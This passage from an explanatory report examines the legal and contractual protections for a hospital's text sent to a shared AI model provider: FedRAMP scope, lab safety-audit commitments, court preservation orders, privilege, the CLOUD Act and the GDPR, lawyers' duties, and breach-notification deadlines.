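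FedRAMP and the impact levels apply to everything inside an agreed boundary, so they cover the serving software and its caches if the model runs inside that boundary. The provider usually trains its models elsewhere and then brings the weights in. An assessor can check that the service doesn't send customers' text out to a training system, but normally has no reason to examine what went into the model. Attestation doesn't show how the provider used data elsewhere either, because it only identifies the software on one machine.

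### The auditors due by 31 December

Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in early December to hire another kind of auditor, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

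These dates add detail to the accord the companies signed in September, but the auditors' own work has no deadline. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The listed commitments don't include isolation between customers. A company or its auditor could include it under "technical safety controls", but "model safety" more naturally refers to what a model might do than to who can read a customer's prompts. Amazon and Microsoft, which run other companies' models for large numbers of customers, are not among the six. For now, the hospital shouldn't count on these audits to check its provider's caches. It could ask whether the audits will cover them and whether it may see the result.

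### When a court orders the provider to keep text

A court can order a provider to retain data it promised to delete, even if the provider has kept all its technical promises. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

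The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. It applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans and to businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models through the API. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or to API customers with zero data retention. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, except for some accounts the publishers had identified. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November, Judge Wang ordered it to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million consumer chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

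A hospital that used the ordinary API had no part in this lawsuit, yet for more than four months its provider had to keep text it had promised to delete. Zero data retention protected customers better because there were no stored logs to preserve. That protection may not be absolute, because in *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, a 2007 copyright case, a federal court in California treated data held briefly in a server's working memory as a record and ordered a website to start saving it.

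If the insurer and the hospital end up in a lawsuit, the insurer could also get the hospital's text from the hospital itself. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and these can include prompts and draft answers. The hospital may refuse if the material is privileged, for example as confidential communication with a lawyer, but an AI model isn't a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that a defendant's exchanges with a consumer version of Claude were not privileged. The defendant had used it without his lawyers' direction, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose such data. A hospital whose lawyers direct the work on a business account would have a stronger argument for privilege. But even an air gap wouldn't excuse it from producing documents that aren't privileged.

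### Where data sits and who can be made to produce it

Many providers let customers choose the region where their data is stored. OpenAI, for example, began offering storage in Europe to business customers in February 2025. The choice determines which country's police could physically seize the disks, but courts in other countries may still be able to give orders to the company that runs them.

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland.

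Even with the Act, US investigators generally need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause of a crime, to get the content of messages stored on European servers. The provider can challenge the demand. The Act adds a special procedure for cases where disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States. The UK and Australia have such agreements, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019.

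Under Article 48 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, a foreign court order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad. The transfer must rest on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, or on another ground that the GDPR accepts. A US provider with European customers could therefore receive an order that it can't obey without breaking European law.

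Providers can't remove this conflict by making promises. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, the head of legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval. He said under oath that he couldn't, but added that it had not happened.

The table applies this to a hospital in France.

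| Arrangement | Where the text is | What a US order to the provider could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| US provider with servers in Virginia | United States | Whatever the provider has kept |
| US provider with servers in Frankfurt | Germany | The same |
| US provider in Frankfurt, with storage keys that only the hospital holds | Germany | Encrypted files, and anything the provider keeps in readable form elsewhere |
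| Open model on the hospital's own machines | France | Nothing, since the provider has no copy |

Moving from Virginia to Frankfurt changes the second column but not the third. To change the third, the hospital has to limit what the provider can read or keep. Even then, US investigators could ask the French authorities for help.

### Duties under the GDPR

The hospital in France decides why and how to use its patients' records, which makes it the "controller" under the GDPR. A provider that handles the records on its behalf is a "processor". Article 28 requires a contract between them, under which the provider must:

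- process personal data only on the hospital's documented instructions
- bind its staff to confidentiality
- get permission before it brings in another processor, and impose the same duties on it
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- give the hospital the information it needs to check compliance, and allow audits.

The rule on other processors applies to the chains of resellers and hardware companies described earlier. If a claims software company sends the hospital's letters through a relay to a rented GPU cloud, the hospital should in principle know about every company involved. The audit right is limited in practice because a provider with thousands of customers can't let each of them inspect machines that hold the others' data, so contracts often direct the customer to a SOC 2 report first.

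If the provider trained its models on the letters for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use and need its own legal justification. The hospital's instructions would no longer cover the training.

Article 32 requires both parties to choose security that suits the risk, and to test it regularly. It mentions encryption but doesn't prescribe a level of separation. After a leak through a shared cache, a regulator would have to ask whether sharing the cache was reasonable for medical records, given the published attacks and the cost of alternatives. A leak doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate.

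### Guidance for lawyers

The hospital's outside law firm may use the same model for clients on both sides of different disputes, and the firm must protect more than personal data. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of anything relating to a client's case.

The association applied this to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024. Lawyers should understand how a tool uses what they enter, by reading its terms and privacy policy or by consulting someone who has. If the tool learns from its inputs, they need the client's informed consent before entering confidential information, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion also warns that such a tool could reveal one client's information to lawyers in the same firm who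 should not have it. A firm with a single account therefore has to separate its clients' information itself, because the provider treats the whole firm as one tenant.

These opinions guide state regulators but don't bind them. The standard they describe applies to the lawyer's efforts, not the result. A lawyer who chose a careful provider and still suffered a leak may have done nothing wrong, but would probably have to tell the client.

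### Who has to disclose a leak

Suppose a fault like Cloudflare's puts part of the hospital's appeal into an answer to the insurer. The provider is likely to learn of it first, but the patient's relationship is with the hospital. Under privacy laws, the provider therefore notifies the hospital, which handles any notice to the patient. For a hospital in the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA applies instead of the GDPR, and which other rules apply depends on the customer.

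| Who must disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, as a processor under the GDPR | The hospital | Without undue delay after becoming aware |
| Hospital, as a controller under the GDPR | The data protection authority | Within 72 hours of becoming aware where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Hospital, as a controller under the GDPR | Patients | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
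| Provider, as the hospital's contractor under HIPAA | The hospital | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| Hospital under HIPAA | Patients | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| Hospital under HIPAA | The US health department | Within the same 60 days if at least 500 people are affected, otherwise within 60 days after the end of the year |
| Company listed on a US stock exchange | Investors | Within four business days of deciding that the incident is material |

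In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when the risk is high.

Deadlines under HIPAA can add up. If a GPU cloud takes 60 days to tell a claims software company about a leak, the software company takes another 60 to tell the hospital, and the hospital takes 60 more to tell patients, the patients find out after almost six months. A shorter deadline in each contract would prevent this. None of these privacy rules generally requires a provider to tell the public, so Cloudflare's long public silence doesn't by itself show that it broke them. Whether it complied depends on whether, and when, it told the customers whose personal data had leaked.

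To notify the affected customers, the provider has to know who they are. It may find the insurer, which received the faulty answer, much easier to identify than the hospital, whose text was in it, especially under zero data retention. If the provider can't identify them, it could warn every customer who used the model during the period, but this would alarm many who weren't affected.

Breach laws also leave a large gap for organisations that oppose each other, because they protect only information about people. If a leak exposes the hospital's negotiating strategy but no patient details, neither the GDPR nor HIPAA requires anyone to report it, however useful it is to the insurer. The hospital would have to rely on its contract, which should define a reportable leak as any exposure of its text to another customer, set a deadline in hours, and require the provider to say what leaked and to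 whom.

The insurer may know about the leak before anyone else. If one of its lawyers reads the answer and recognises the hospital's draft, the American Bar Association's Rule 4.4(b) may apply. Under that rule, lawyers who receive a document must promptly notify the sender if they know, or should know, that it was sent by mistake. It is doubtful that a passage in a model's answer counts as a document the hospital "sent". A claims clerk who isn't a lawyer has no such professional rule to follow and may assume the model made the passage up.
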